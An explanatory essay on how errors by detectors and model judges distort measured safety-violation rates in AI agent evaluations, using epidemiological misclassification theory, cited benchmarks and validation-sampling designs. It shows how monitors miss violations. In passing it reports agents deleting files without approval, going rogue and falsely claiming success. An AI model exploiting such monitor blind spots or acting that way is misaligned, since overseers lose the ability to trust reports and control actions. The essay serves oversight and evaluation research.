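When the true violation rate is 2%, a drop of one percentage point in the detector's specificity raises the measured rate by 0.98 points, while the same drop in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.02 points.

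Raising the example judge's sensitivity to 100% would make the measured rate slightly less accurate, at 6.9%, because the two missed violations would no longer offset any of the false alarms. Raising its specificity to 99% instead would bring the measured rate down to 2.8%.

At a true rate of 2%, the positive predictive value is 18 / 67, or 27%, so nearly three out of four flagged runs comply with the rule. The measured rate also changes little with the agent's behaviour in this range. An agent that never breaks the rule still has a measured rate of 5.0% on average.

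A measured rate of zero is evidence of high specificity. OpenAI's figure of 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra's destructive actions implies that the grader raised few or no false alarms in those runs, but the grader could still have missed most violations.

Vaccine researchers face the same asymmetry. *Bias correction methods for test-negative designs in the presence of misclassification* (Endo, Funk and Kucharski, 2020) analyses studies that test patients with similar symptoms for one disease and compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. When few patients have the disease, the bias depends mostly on the test's specificity, and a drop from 100% to 97% can shift the estimated vaccine effectiveness by 10 to 15 percentage points. When about 60% of patients have it, sensitivity and specificity matter almost equally.

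### Two agents, one error rate

Readers often care less about a single rate than about which of two agents is safer. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both agents, its false alarms raise both measured rates and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, discuss this formula for comparing disease rates in two populations. The factor is 0.85 for the example judge, so true rates of 2% and 1% become measured rates of 6.7% and 5.85%. The ranking is correct, and the difference shrinks only from 1 percentage point to 0.85. But the ratio shrinks from 2 to about 1.15, so an agent that breaks the rule twice as often as another appears to break it only about 15% more often.

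Endo and colleagues describe the factor, known as the Youden index, as the amount of information that remains in the test results. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. If the judge misjudges fewer than half of the violations and fewer than half of the compliant runs, the factor is positive and the agents keep their ranking on average.

Detecting the smaller difference takes more data, partly because the false alarms add random variation. An evaluator would need about 2,300 runs per agent with perfect verdicts, and about 12,800 with the example judge, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between true rates of 2% and 1%.

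Epidemiologists call errors *non-differential* if their probabilities are the same in the groups compared, and *differential* otherwise. A common rule of thumb is that non-differential errors bias a comparison towards no difference. Many researchers conclude from this that the true difference must be larger than the one they measured. Gullen and colleagues took "some comfort" in the comparison being conservative, but cautioned that sampling variation could still make an observed difference too large.

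That conclusion applies to the average over many studies, not necessarily to any single study. In *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raised their risk of disease by 50%. Each study classified exposure with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. On average, the studies estimated the increase at 28%, but 19% of them overestimated the true effect and 9% found that exposure lowered the risk.

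Chance affects a study's estimate because the people in the study may not be typical and because equal probabilities of error do not guarantee equal numbers of errors. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, isolated the effect of misclassification by comparing each simulated study with the same study under perfect classification. In a scenario with 95% sensitivity and perfect specificity, misclassification raised the estimate in 46% of the studies, although it slightly lowered the average. In scenarios with much larger errors, it lowered almost every estimate.

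Both simulations concern errors about who was exposed. The equivalent error in an agent evaluation would be mistaking which agent produced a run, and an evaluator normally knows that. But chance also affects errors about the outcome. Suppose an evaluator uses the example judge to grade 1,000 runs from each of two agents, whose true violation rates are 2% and 1%. The measured difference exceeds the true difference more than 40% of the time. The agent with the higher true rate gets the lower measured rate about a fifth of the time, compared with about 3% under perfect verdicts.

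An AI paper, *SARSteer* (2025), makes the inference that Jurek and colleagues warn against. It presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests. In a check of 500 responses, the judge wrongly called 43 safe responses unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. The paper concludes that the measured rates of successful attacks are upper bounds, which is reasonable given those errors. It also concludes that the method's benefit is, "if anything", underestimated. That holds on average if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the method. But the false alarms came from harmless responses that mentioned a dangerous topic, and a method that changes how a model refuses could easily change how often such responses appear.

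### When error rates differ between agents

Differential error can shrink, enlarge or reverse the measured difference between two agents, and when violations are rare, a small gap in specificity is enough to do so. Suppose the true rates are again 2% and 1%, and the judge's specificity is 95% on the worse agent's runs but 94.1% on the better agent's. Both measured rates are then about 6.7%, and any further drop in specificity on the better agent's runs makes that agent look worse than the other. If specificity is instead 94% on the worse agent's runs and 95% on the better agent's, the measured difference is 1.8 points, nearly twice the true one.

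Because of the size of these effects, Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions*, attributes most of the bias in comparisons based on medical screening to false positive rates, especially the difference in those rates between groups. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* warns that error rates that are only approximately equal do not guarantee a bias towards no difference.

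Differences in sensitivity between groups also matter if specificity is high enough. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated tests with perfect specificity. When sensitivity was 97.5% in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, the vaccine looked less effective than it was. When the figures were swapped, it looked more effective. At a specificity of 99%, it looked less effective in every scenario, because false positives outweighed the difference in sensitivity.

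A detector can have differential error per trajectory even if it is equally accurate on every step. Consider two invented agents under the file-deletion rule. Agent A breaks the rule in 4% of its runs, and in the others it gets the user's approval after 25 steps. Agent B breaks it in 2% of its runs, and in the others it reads more files first and gets approval after 75 steps. The *approve* detector makes no mistakes, and the *delete* detector has a step specificity of 99.8% for both agents.

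A compliant run by agent A has a 1 − 0.998^25, or 4.9%, chance of at least one false *delete* before approval, and a compliant run by agent B has a 1 − 0.998^75, or 13.9%, chance. For simplicity, sensitivity per trajectory is 90% for both agents.

| Per 1,000 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 40 | 20 |
| Real violations flagged | 36 | 18 |
| Compliant runs wrongly flagged | 47 | 137 |
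| Measured rate | 8.3% | 15.5% |

Agent B is twice as safe as agent A and looks almost twice as dangerous, because it works more carefully before it asks.

More runs would not correct the bias. With 1,000 runs per agent, a 95% confidence interval for the measured difference is about 4.4 to 10.0 points in agent A's favour. With 10,000, it is about 6.3 to 8.1 points. Both intervals exclude the true difference, which is 2 points in agent B's favour. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the general point that if a model judge's accuracy differs between the two systems, more tasks only make the biased conclusion more precise.

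High overall accuracy does not protect the comparison either. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the epidemiological results to language model evaluations and argues that a difference in signed error between the groups biases the comparison. Signed error counts false alarms as positive and misses as negative. A judge could be 95% accurate on both agents and still favour one of them if its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one and mostly misses on the other.

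### What makes the errors differ

**Trajectory length.** Researchers have shown only parts of this mechanism. Run lengths differ between agents. In *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents, weaker models more often produced long trajectories without completing the task. Judges also do worse on long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models graded the individual steps of tool-using agents and were 3.8 to 13.5 points less accurate on the longest quarter of trajectories. The invented example assumes constant accuracy per step, so such a decline could make the distortion larger. However, long runs may simply come from harder tasks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another, but its preregistered test of trajectory length has not yet been run on real agents.

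**Writing style.** Judge accuracy varies with the model under test, at least for single responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on the outputs of four models. On the same kind of request, one judge was 45% accurate on one model's outputs and 58% accurate on another's. The paper attributes this gap to differences in how the models respond, but it did not vary style separately. Its sample contained only responses that another judge had flagged, which makes the accuracy figures lower than they would be on ordinary outputs. Style could plausibly affect verdicts about whole agent runs too, especially for a predicate such as *approve*, where a detector has to interpret both the agent's question and the user's answer.

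Several studies of quality scoring have found that judges favour models from their own developer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), most judges gave related models too much credit, and the effect was strongest for GPT-5 on coding tasks. Two Llama judges gave related models too little credit on health questions. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families.

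Judges also favor their own model family when they score agents. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled customer complaints, and each judge gave its largest advantage to its own family. In *GAUGE* (2026), which evaluates agents in conversations with simulated users, the preference amounted to 0.75 points on a 7-point scale.

It is less clear whether this carries over to verdicts about safety violations. A judge that is lenient toward related models would miss more of their violations and raise fewer false alarms on their compliant runs, and both effects would lower their measured violation rates. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind in its failure rates.

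It is plausible but not established that a judge's error rate differs between failed and completed attempts. A judge may detect an unapproved deletion more readily if the task then fails, because the log contains error messages or an apology. If so, it would miss more violations by an agent that recovers and finishes the task.

The nearest evidence comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It had no way to detect these faults, and it flagged the original, correct runs at the same rates. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those types and none of the 100 correct runs. A judge's errors can therefore depend on whether a fault leaves traces in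 what the judge reads, but the experiment did not compare agents with different failure rates.

### Do rankings reverse in practice?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case from research on attacks meant to make models produce harmful content. Under a rule-based grader, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against one model and 40% against another. Under a model judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. If both graders had measured the same thing better than chance, and each had the same error rates on both models, they should have ranked the models in the same order, apart from sampling variation. We cannot tell from these rates alone which grader was wrong.

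*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack method's measured success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. The method with the highest measured rate had the lowest corrected rate. That method makes many attempts at each request and counts a single flag as success, so false positives accumulate over attempts much as they do over the steps of a long run.

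Other rankings have changed little or not at all. *WorldBench* reran its judged evaluations with three judges and compared them with human labels on 400 items, and all nine agents kept the same order. Only two of its seven evaluation functions rely on a judge, which limits how far judging errors could move an agent in the ranking. The ranking in *GAUGE* also stayed much the same, even though the judges favored their own model families.

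Those benchmarks compare how well agents do their jobs, which can vary widely. Comparing violation rates of 1% and 2% leaves much less room for error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes comparisons between models as more fragile than estimates for a single model, because a judge calibrated on one model may be less well calibrated on another.

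## How often are the detectors and judges in use wrong?

Published error rates for detectors and judges vary widely and come mostly from benchmark papers. Some judges catch nearly every violation but also flag many harmless runs, while others rarely raise a false alarm but miss most violations.

### Errors on single steps

Alamdari and colleagues tested six language models on labelling steps for TRAC. The reference labels came from programs that read each predicate directly from the environment's state.

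| Environment | Accuracy of the smallest model (Qwen-7B) | Accuracy of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery (IPC-Trucks) | 77% | 78–79% |
| Cooking (TextWorld) | 87% | 98–99% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 98% | 98–99% |

Accuracy alone cannot predict errors in the verdicts, because it counts misses and false alarms together. Suppose an agent deletes a file at 20 of 1,000 steps. A detector that flags nothing is 98% accurate. So is one that catches all 20 deletions but wrongly flags 20 other steps. Under the rule "the agent never deletes a file", the first detector reports a violation rate of 0%, while the second catches every violation but also flags many clean runs.

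The audit in the same paper has a similar limitation because it scored TRAC and the judges over 40 runs with F1. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and ignores true negatives, so readers cannot calculate specificity from it. TRAC scored higher than the judges even in package delivery, where more than one label in five was wrong, but readers cannot tell from the scores how many of the wrong labels changed a verdict.

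The judges also had a harder task than the labellers. In package delivery, a judge had to check every action against 27 rules in a single answer, while the labeller looked at one action at a time. In the paper's tests on synthetic logs, accuracy fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. A judge checking only the file-deletion rule might therefore do better than this comparison suggests.

*SafePred* (2026) reports false positives separately from accuracy. It compared four guardrails (detectors that check an agent's actions for safety) on annotated trajectories from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. Each guardrail labelled every step safe or unsafe.

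| Guardrail | Step accuracy | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 78.9% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.4% | 2.5% |
| HarmonyGuard | 89.5% | 5.2% |
| SafePred | 90.6% | 4.5% |

HarmonyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are almost equally accurate, but HarmonyGuard wrongly flags twice as many safe steps. If errors were independent across steps, HarmonyGuard would flag at least one step in 41% of safe ten-step runs, compared with 22% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

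The table also shows that misses were more common than false positives. The gpt-oss guardrail mislabelled 10.6% of steps, and false positives account for at most 2.5 percentage points of that, so at least three quarters of its errors were unsafe steps it missed. By the same calculation, more than half of the errors were misses for each of the other three.

*OSGuard* (2026) found the same tendency in detectors that check the actions of computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as a guardrail, had a step sensitivity of 48% for unsafe actions and a positive predictive value of 77%. For every 100 unsafe actions, it missed 52 and wrongly flagged about 14 other actions as unsafe. DeAction, another guardrail running on the same model, had a sensitivity of 21% and a positive predictive value of 82%. A detector's error rate can therefore depend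 on its instructions and surrounding software as well as its model.

A guard model that judges whole trajectories well may not judge single steps well. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG, a 4-billion-parameter guard model, was better than the general model it was built on at judging whole trajectories but worse at judging single steps.

### Whole trajectories with planted faults

Mohammadi simulated a support desk that handles refund requests. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones by changing a single step of a correct run. The program made 50 runs for each of six types of fault, such as skipping the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount, or adding an invented promise to the reply. Because the program planted every fault, the reference labels are exact.

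| Judge | Faulty runs flagged (sensitivity) | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check each step | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check each step | 99% | 100% |
| Eight fixed rules, no language model | 67% | 0% |

The smaller model has the highest sensitivity, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its *clean parent*, the correct run from which the program made it. The measure is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean parents flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

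Some planted faults changed what happened to the customer's money or left the case unresolved, while others left the outcome correct. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 84% of the first group and 45% of the second. Subtracting its flag rate on the clean parents leaves 39 percentage points for the first group and only 5 for the second. Almost all of its apparent success on the second group therefore came from a general tendency to flag, whether or not a fault was present.

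However, the experiment cannot show that the visible outcome caused this gap. Only one type of fault in each group changed the reply: a run that stopped early in one group and an invented promise in the other. This judge could detect only those two types, so the gap could simply be a difference between them.

The step-checking judge did much better, flagging 98% of the faults that changed the outcome and 77% of those that did not. Nearly all its misses were invented promises in the final reply, even though its input included that reply. It flagged one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

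The wording of the task also mattered. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the same model scored 69 points when it saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, and 100 when it was asked to check each step.

Even a software update changed the judge's verdicts. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of the 400 runs, and its false alarms on the 100 correct runs fell from 33 to 23.

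### Planted faults and natural ones

An evaluator can plant a known fault in a run to test whether a judge catches it, and can also give the judge the original run, without the fault, to check whether it would have flagged the run anyway. These tests don't show which faults agents commit, how often they commit them, or whether natural faults look like the planted ones.

Mohammadi checked this on a small scale by having a language model handle 60 refund requests. The fixed rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of them, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if the request had been resolved. The planted early stops all ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request,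 which is easier to recognise as unfinished.

Tests with planted faults may also overstate specificity, because their correct runs follow a script. The judge flagged none of 141 scripted runs but 4 of the 47 natural runs that had passed the rules. Each of those four repeats a call, so some may contain real faults that the rules do not cover. The numbers are small, and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but the difference is a reason not to apply error rates measured on planted faults to real logs.

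The share of faulty runs, three in four, was also artificial. If only 5% of runs were faulty, the positive predictive value would be 9% for the reply-only judge and 100% for the step-checking judge at its observed error rates. But the step-checking judge's zero false alarms in 100 runs are statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, and at 3.6% its positive predictive value would be only 55%.

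### Judges checked against human labels

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants that keep a memory of earlier tasks. The assistants answered each email twice, once with memory and once without, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged whether each response was unsafe. The judge read one response at a time, with any retrieved memory, rather than whole trajectories. A person then labelled 855 of the pairs of responses.

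| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, according to the person | 83 | 177 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 79 (95%) | 175 (99%) |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |
| Violation rate by human labels | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Violation rate by the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |

The judge's error in this evaluation was differential, since its false-alarm rate was almost four times as high for responses written with memory as for those written without it. Memory added 11 percentage points to the violation rate according to the human labels, but 20 according to the judge's. The study's main measure counts only violations caused by memory. The automated procedure found 161 of these, and the human labeler found 81. Al-Tawaha and colleagues call their published rates upper bounds, which fits these figures.

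The judge's accuracy also varied by type of violation. For breaches of confidentiality, it raised 95 false alarms and 61 correct flags. For responses that contradicted earlier facts or commitments, it raised 8 false alarms and 33 correct flags. Al-Tawaha and colleagues sorted all 159 disagreements by cause. In almost half, the judge had flagged ordinary office work as a violation, and in another 19%, it had flagged information that the response did not contain.

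The overestimate is even larger for web agents. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories. One question was whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, which is close to a safety violation. On this question, a judge based on GPT-4o mini, tested with four kinds of input, had a sensitivity between 32% and 76% and a positive predictive value of about 7%.

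The ratio of the measured rate to the true rate equals sensitivity divided by positive predictive value, so this judge reported about 5 to 11 times as many runs with side effects as the experts did. GPT-4o mini is far behind current models, so these figures are weak evidence about the judges of late 2026.

The judge in *StepShield* (2026), which looks for agents that go rogue, did much better, with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. But just 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, so only about 60% of its flags were correct, and the measured rate would be 12.9%. A guard that searched for fixed patterns had a sensitivity of 86% but wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless cases.

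The studies with newer judges mostly report agreement, which, like accuracy, doesn't separate false alarms from misses. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 randomly chosen interactions, or 89.7%. The measured violation rate in the sample would be about 10 percentage points too high if all 31 disagreements were false alarms, about 10 points too low if all were misses, and almost exactly right if they were evenly split.

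In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 trajectories and agreed on 128 of them. The GPT-5.4 judge matched their shared label on 109 of the 128, or 85%. That figure excludes the 32 trajectories the annotators disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge.

### Which error is commoner?

Neither false alarms nor misses are consistently more common. The table shows judges with separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, including the one that Zhan and colleagues tested on household tasks. The last column gives the true violation rate at which false alarms and misses cancel out. If the true rate is lower than that, the judge overstates it on average.

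| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors cancel at a true rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, responses with memory | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| *StepShield*, model judge | 95% | 94% | 55% |
| Mohammadi, reply only | 61% | 67% | 46% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 17% | 95% | 6% |
| Mohammadi, each step | 86% | 100% | 0% |

If the true violation rate were 2%, four of these five judges would overstate it, including the one that misses over 80% of violations. The fifth raised no false alarms on scripted runs but might well raise some on natural ones.

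The question put to the judge may partly explain the differences. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave their judge a list of violation types to look for, and it flagged too many violations. Judges asked to confirm that work is correct often accept incorrect work. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 language models checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Lù and colleagues describe a web agent that failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. But these studies also differ in their tasks and models, so the effect of the question alone remains uncertain.

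Judges seem to have particular trouble with violations that can be seen only by comparing several turns. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined their own company's food-ordering agent, which must get the customer's explicit confirmation before placing an order, a rule much like the file-deletion rule. Human reviewers read the transcripts and compared their findings with the output of the automated quality gate, which includes a model judge. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another, which had 100 conversations. By the reviewers' rough assessment, the gate did better on problems visible in one message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than on problems with confirmations or the contents of the cart.

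However, these misses came mainly from the software around the model. The model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described a problem with a confirmation or the cart. The scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The scores also had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the notes were correct, but their results still show that this software can bring a judge's sensitivity close to zero.

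The evidence on whether judges make more errors on longer trajectories is mixed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an earlier analysis of three judges on the AgentRewardBench data. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. These figures concern success rather than safety, and according to the paper, they do not show that length caused the drop.

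The synthetic logs of Alamdari and colleagues isolate the effect of distance better, because the events were random and only the gap between the relevant ones changed, from 1 to 1,000 steps. Models lost accuracy as the gap grew. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that their judge's errors do not depend on how much memory the assistant has accumulated, but they infer this from the causes of the errors and do not report error rates for different amounts of memory. A larger memory could plausibly give the judge more material to confuse with the response.

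## How should detector errors be measured in a validation substudy?

Published error rates vary too much to borrow, so evaluators have to measure the errors of the detector or judge they use. In a validation substudy, they obtain reference labels for a sample of trajectories and compare those labels with the detector's output. Epidemiologists do the same when they identify patients by codes in hospital databases and then check some of the medical records. They have worked out most of the design problems.

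Suppose the example judge, which has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity per trajectory, grades 10,000 runs, 2% of which violate the file-deletion rule.

| | Violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Judge does not flag it | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The evaluator knows only the totals on the right, and has to estimate the other numbers from a few hundred reference labels.

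### Internal and external substudies

A validation substudy can be *internal*, drawing its trajectories from the evaluation itself, or *external*, using other data such as a public benchmark with human labels or an earlier evaluation of a different agent. External data save labelling, but they help only if the judge flags the same share of violations, and the same share of compliant runs, in both datasets. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a requirement that the two groups be exchangeable.

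A judge that catches 90% of violations involving a plain delete command may catch far fewer if the agent destroys files by overwriting them. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, a paper on measurement error in medical data, recommends comparing the validation and main study populations on factors associated with the errors. For agents, these could include run length, the available tools and how users phrase approvals.

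Positive predictive value transfers worst, because it changes with the violation rate even when the judge's behaviour stays the same. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula for converting it:

odds of a violation after a flag = Se / (1 − Sp) × odds of a violation before it

For the example judge, the multiplier is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. In a benchmark where half the runs are violations, 95% of the judge's flags would be correct, compared with 27% in the evaluation above. The conversion assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, which Ii and colleagues say researchers should justify.

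That assumption can fail even when the task stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as the style of a model's output could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a judge that graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its Youden index was 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. The second model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it about 13 points behind, and correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

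The measured violation rate can sometimes reveal that error rates from the validation substudy do not apply to the full evaluation. A specificity of 95% implies that the judge flags about 5% of runs even if the agent never breaks the rule. If the judge flags only 2% of runs in a large evaluation, that specificity does not apply there. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such a conflict can mean that the validation data do not transfer. This check can miss wrong error rates, because they can also be compatible with the measured rate.

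### Three ways to draw the sample

As Fox, Lash and Bodnar (2020) explain in *Common misconceptions about validation studies*, the way researchers draw the sample determines which quantities they can validly estimate, and how precisely. Ehrenstein, Hellfritzsch and colleagues, in *Validation of algorithms in studies based on routinely collected health data*, distinguish three designs, which look like this for agent runs:

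| Sampling | Example | Direct estimates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 400 of the 10,000 runs | Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and the true violation rate | Contains only about 8 violations |
| By verdict | 200 flagged and 200 unflagged runs | Positive predictive value, and the share of unflagged runs that comply | Needs weighting to give sensitivity and specificity |
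| By true status | 200 known violations and 200 known compliant runs | Sensitivity and specificity | Gives neither the violation rate nor the positive predictive value |

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) illustrates the last limitation with a study of spinal abscesses that compared 63 patients with 126 controls. Three classic symptoms occurred together in five patients and one control, so the study reported a positive predictive value of 83%. But the researchers had chosen two controls per patient, which fixed the share of people with an abscess at one third. If 1% of similar people had an abscess, the predictive value would be about 9%.

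### Weighting a sample drawn by verdict

Suppose the evaluator labels 200 flagged and 200 unflagged runs, and finds 54 violations among the flagged runs and one among the unflagged runs. Each flagged run in the sample represents 670 / 200, or 3.35, runs in the evaluation, and each unflagged run represents 9,330 / 200, or 46.65. Multiplying the counts by these weights gives about 181 violations caught, 47 missed, 489 false alarms and 9,283 compliant runs correctly left unflagged.

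| | Unweighted | Weighted | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98% | 79% | 90% |
| Specificity | 58% | 95% | 95% |

The unweighted figures are wrong because the sample contains 30% of flagged runs but only 2% of unflagged ones, so it underrepresents both misses and correct passes.

Weighting removes this bias, but the sensitivity estimate is still very imprecise. About 65% of such samples would contain no missed violations and would give an estimated sensitivity of 100%. A sample with two missed violations would give an estimate of about 66%.

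A medical example has the same weakness. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) considers an algorithm that flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients, and find 49 real cases in the flagged group and 3 in the unflagged group. The unweighted sensitivity is 94%, and the weighted one is 62%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 68% for the weighted figure, which is much too narrow because the 60 projected misses are based on only three observed ones. The paper's own interval for the unflagged group runs from 21 to 162 misses, which corresponds to a sensitivity between about 82% and 38%.

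The evaluator can also sample on other information. Selection may depend on anything recorded for every case but, given those records, not on the case's true status, as Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020) state in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*. An evaluator may oversample long runs, or runs with scores just below the judge's threshold, as long as every kind of run has a known chance of selection. Adding a few runs because a colleague remembers them as suspicious would break this condition.

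Disagreement between two judges is another useful basis for sampling. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models, two judges graded the same 3,000 answers. One of the researchers labelled all 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and 252 of those on which they agreed. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, the main judge matched the human label on 91.4% of answers. Labelling some of the agreements was necessary because both judges can make the same mistake.

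### When people check only the flagged trajectories

Checking only the flagged runs gives a sound estimate of positive predictive value. In the example, reading all 670 would let the evaluator remove the 490 false alarms and report a rate of 1.8%, close to the true 2%. But the evaluator would report the same 1.8% if the judge had missed 2,000 violations instead of 20. The flagged runs include only the violations that the judge caught, so the evaluator can't estimate its sensitivity from them alone.

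When a study checks cases that test positive more often than those that test negative, and leaves out the unchecked cases, it overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. Epidemiologists call this *partial verification bias*. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example, a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% for appendicitis and a specificity of 5%, which made it look useless as a sign. But surgeons rarely operated on children without that pain, so the study left out most of the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis.

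Checking unflagged runs less thoroughly causes a related problem. If people read flagged runs in full but only skim the final message of the others, they will count some violations that the detector missed as compliant, so both sensitivity and specificity will look too high. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of elbow injuries in which every patient who could not straighten the arm had an X-ray, while most of the others had only a later follow-up. Among those who could straighten it, X-rays showed fractures in 2 of 58, and follow-up found problems in 3 of 253.

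A detector's labels can be least accurate in the cases that nobody plans to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic verifier and a model judge to decide whether citations were real. The combination agreed with blind human labels 96% of the time, but that figure could not distinguish it from a judge that called every citation real. The researchers then labelled 150 more citations from four groups. When the judge had overruled the verifier and accepted a citation, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. Accuracy was lowest for citations that the verifier had accepted and the judge had never examined, where 12 of 20 labels were correct.

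### How many trajectories are enough?

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of compliant runs, the probability that it flags none of n independently sampled compliant runs is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. An evaluator who sees no false alarms in 299 such runs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below any small p, at the same confidence, takes roughly 3 / p compliant runs with no false alarms.

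| False-positive rate to rule out | Compliant runs needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These bounds are one-sided. Mohammadi's 3.6% for zero false alarms in 100 runs is the upper end of a two-sided interval, and the one-sided bound would be 3.0%.

A single false alarm raises the number of runs needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473. A judge with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 299 runs, so the evaluator should plan for more runs. The right bound depends on how rare violations are, since false alarms distort low violation rates most.

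Smaller substudies can leave the true rate very uncertain. In an HIV example from Edwards and colleagues, the estimate of a rapid test's specificity comes from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.1% to 16%. In the main study, 5.3% of people tested positive, so the validation data cannot rule out that all of those results were false positives.

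Sampling by verdict measures the false-positive rate more efficiently than random sampling. In the example, labeling 200 flagged runs would narrow the estimate to between about 4.6% and 5.4%, while labeling a random sample of 400 runs would leave it between about 3% and 7%.

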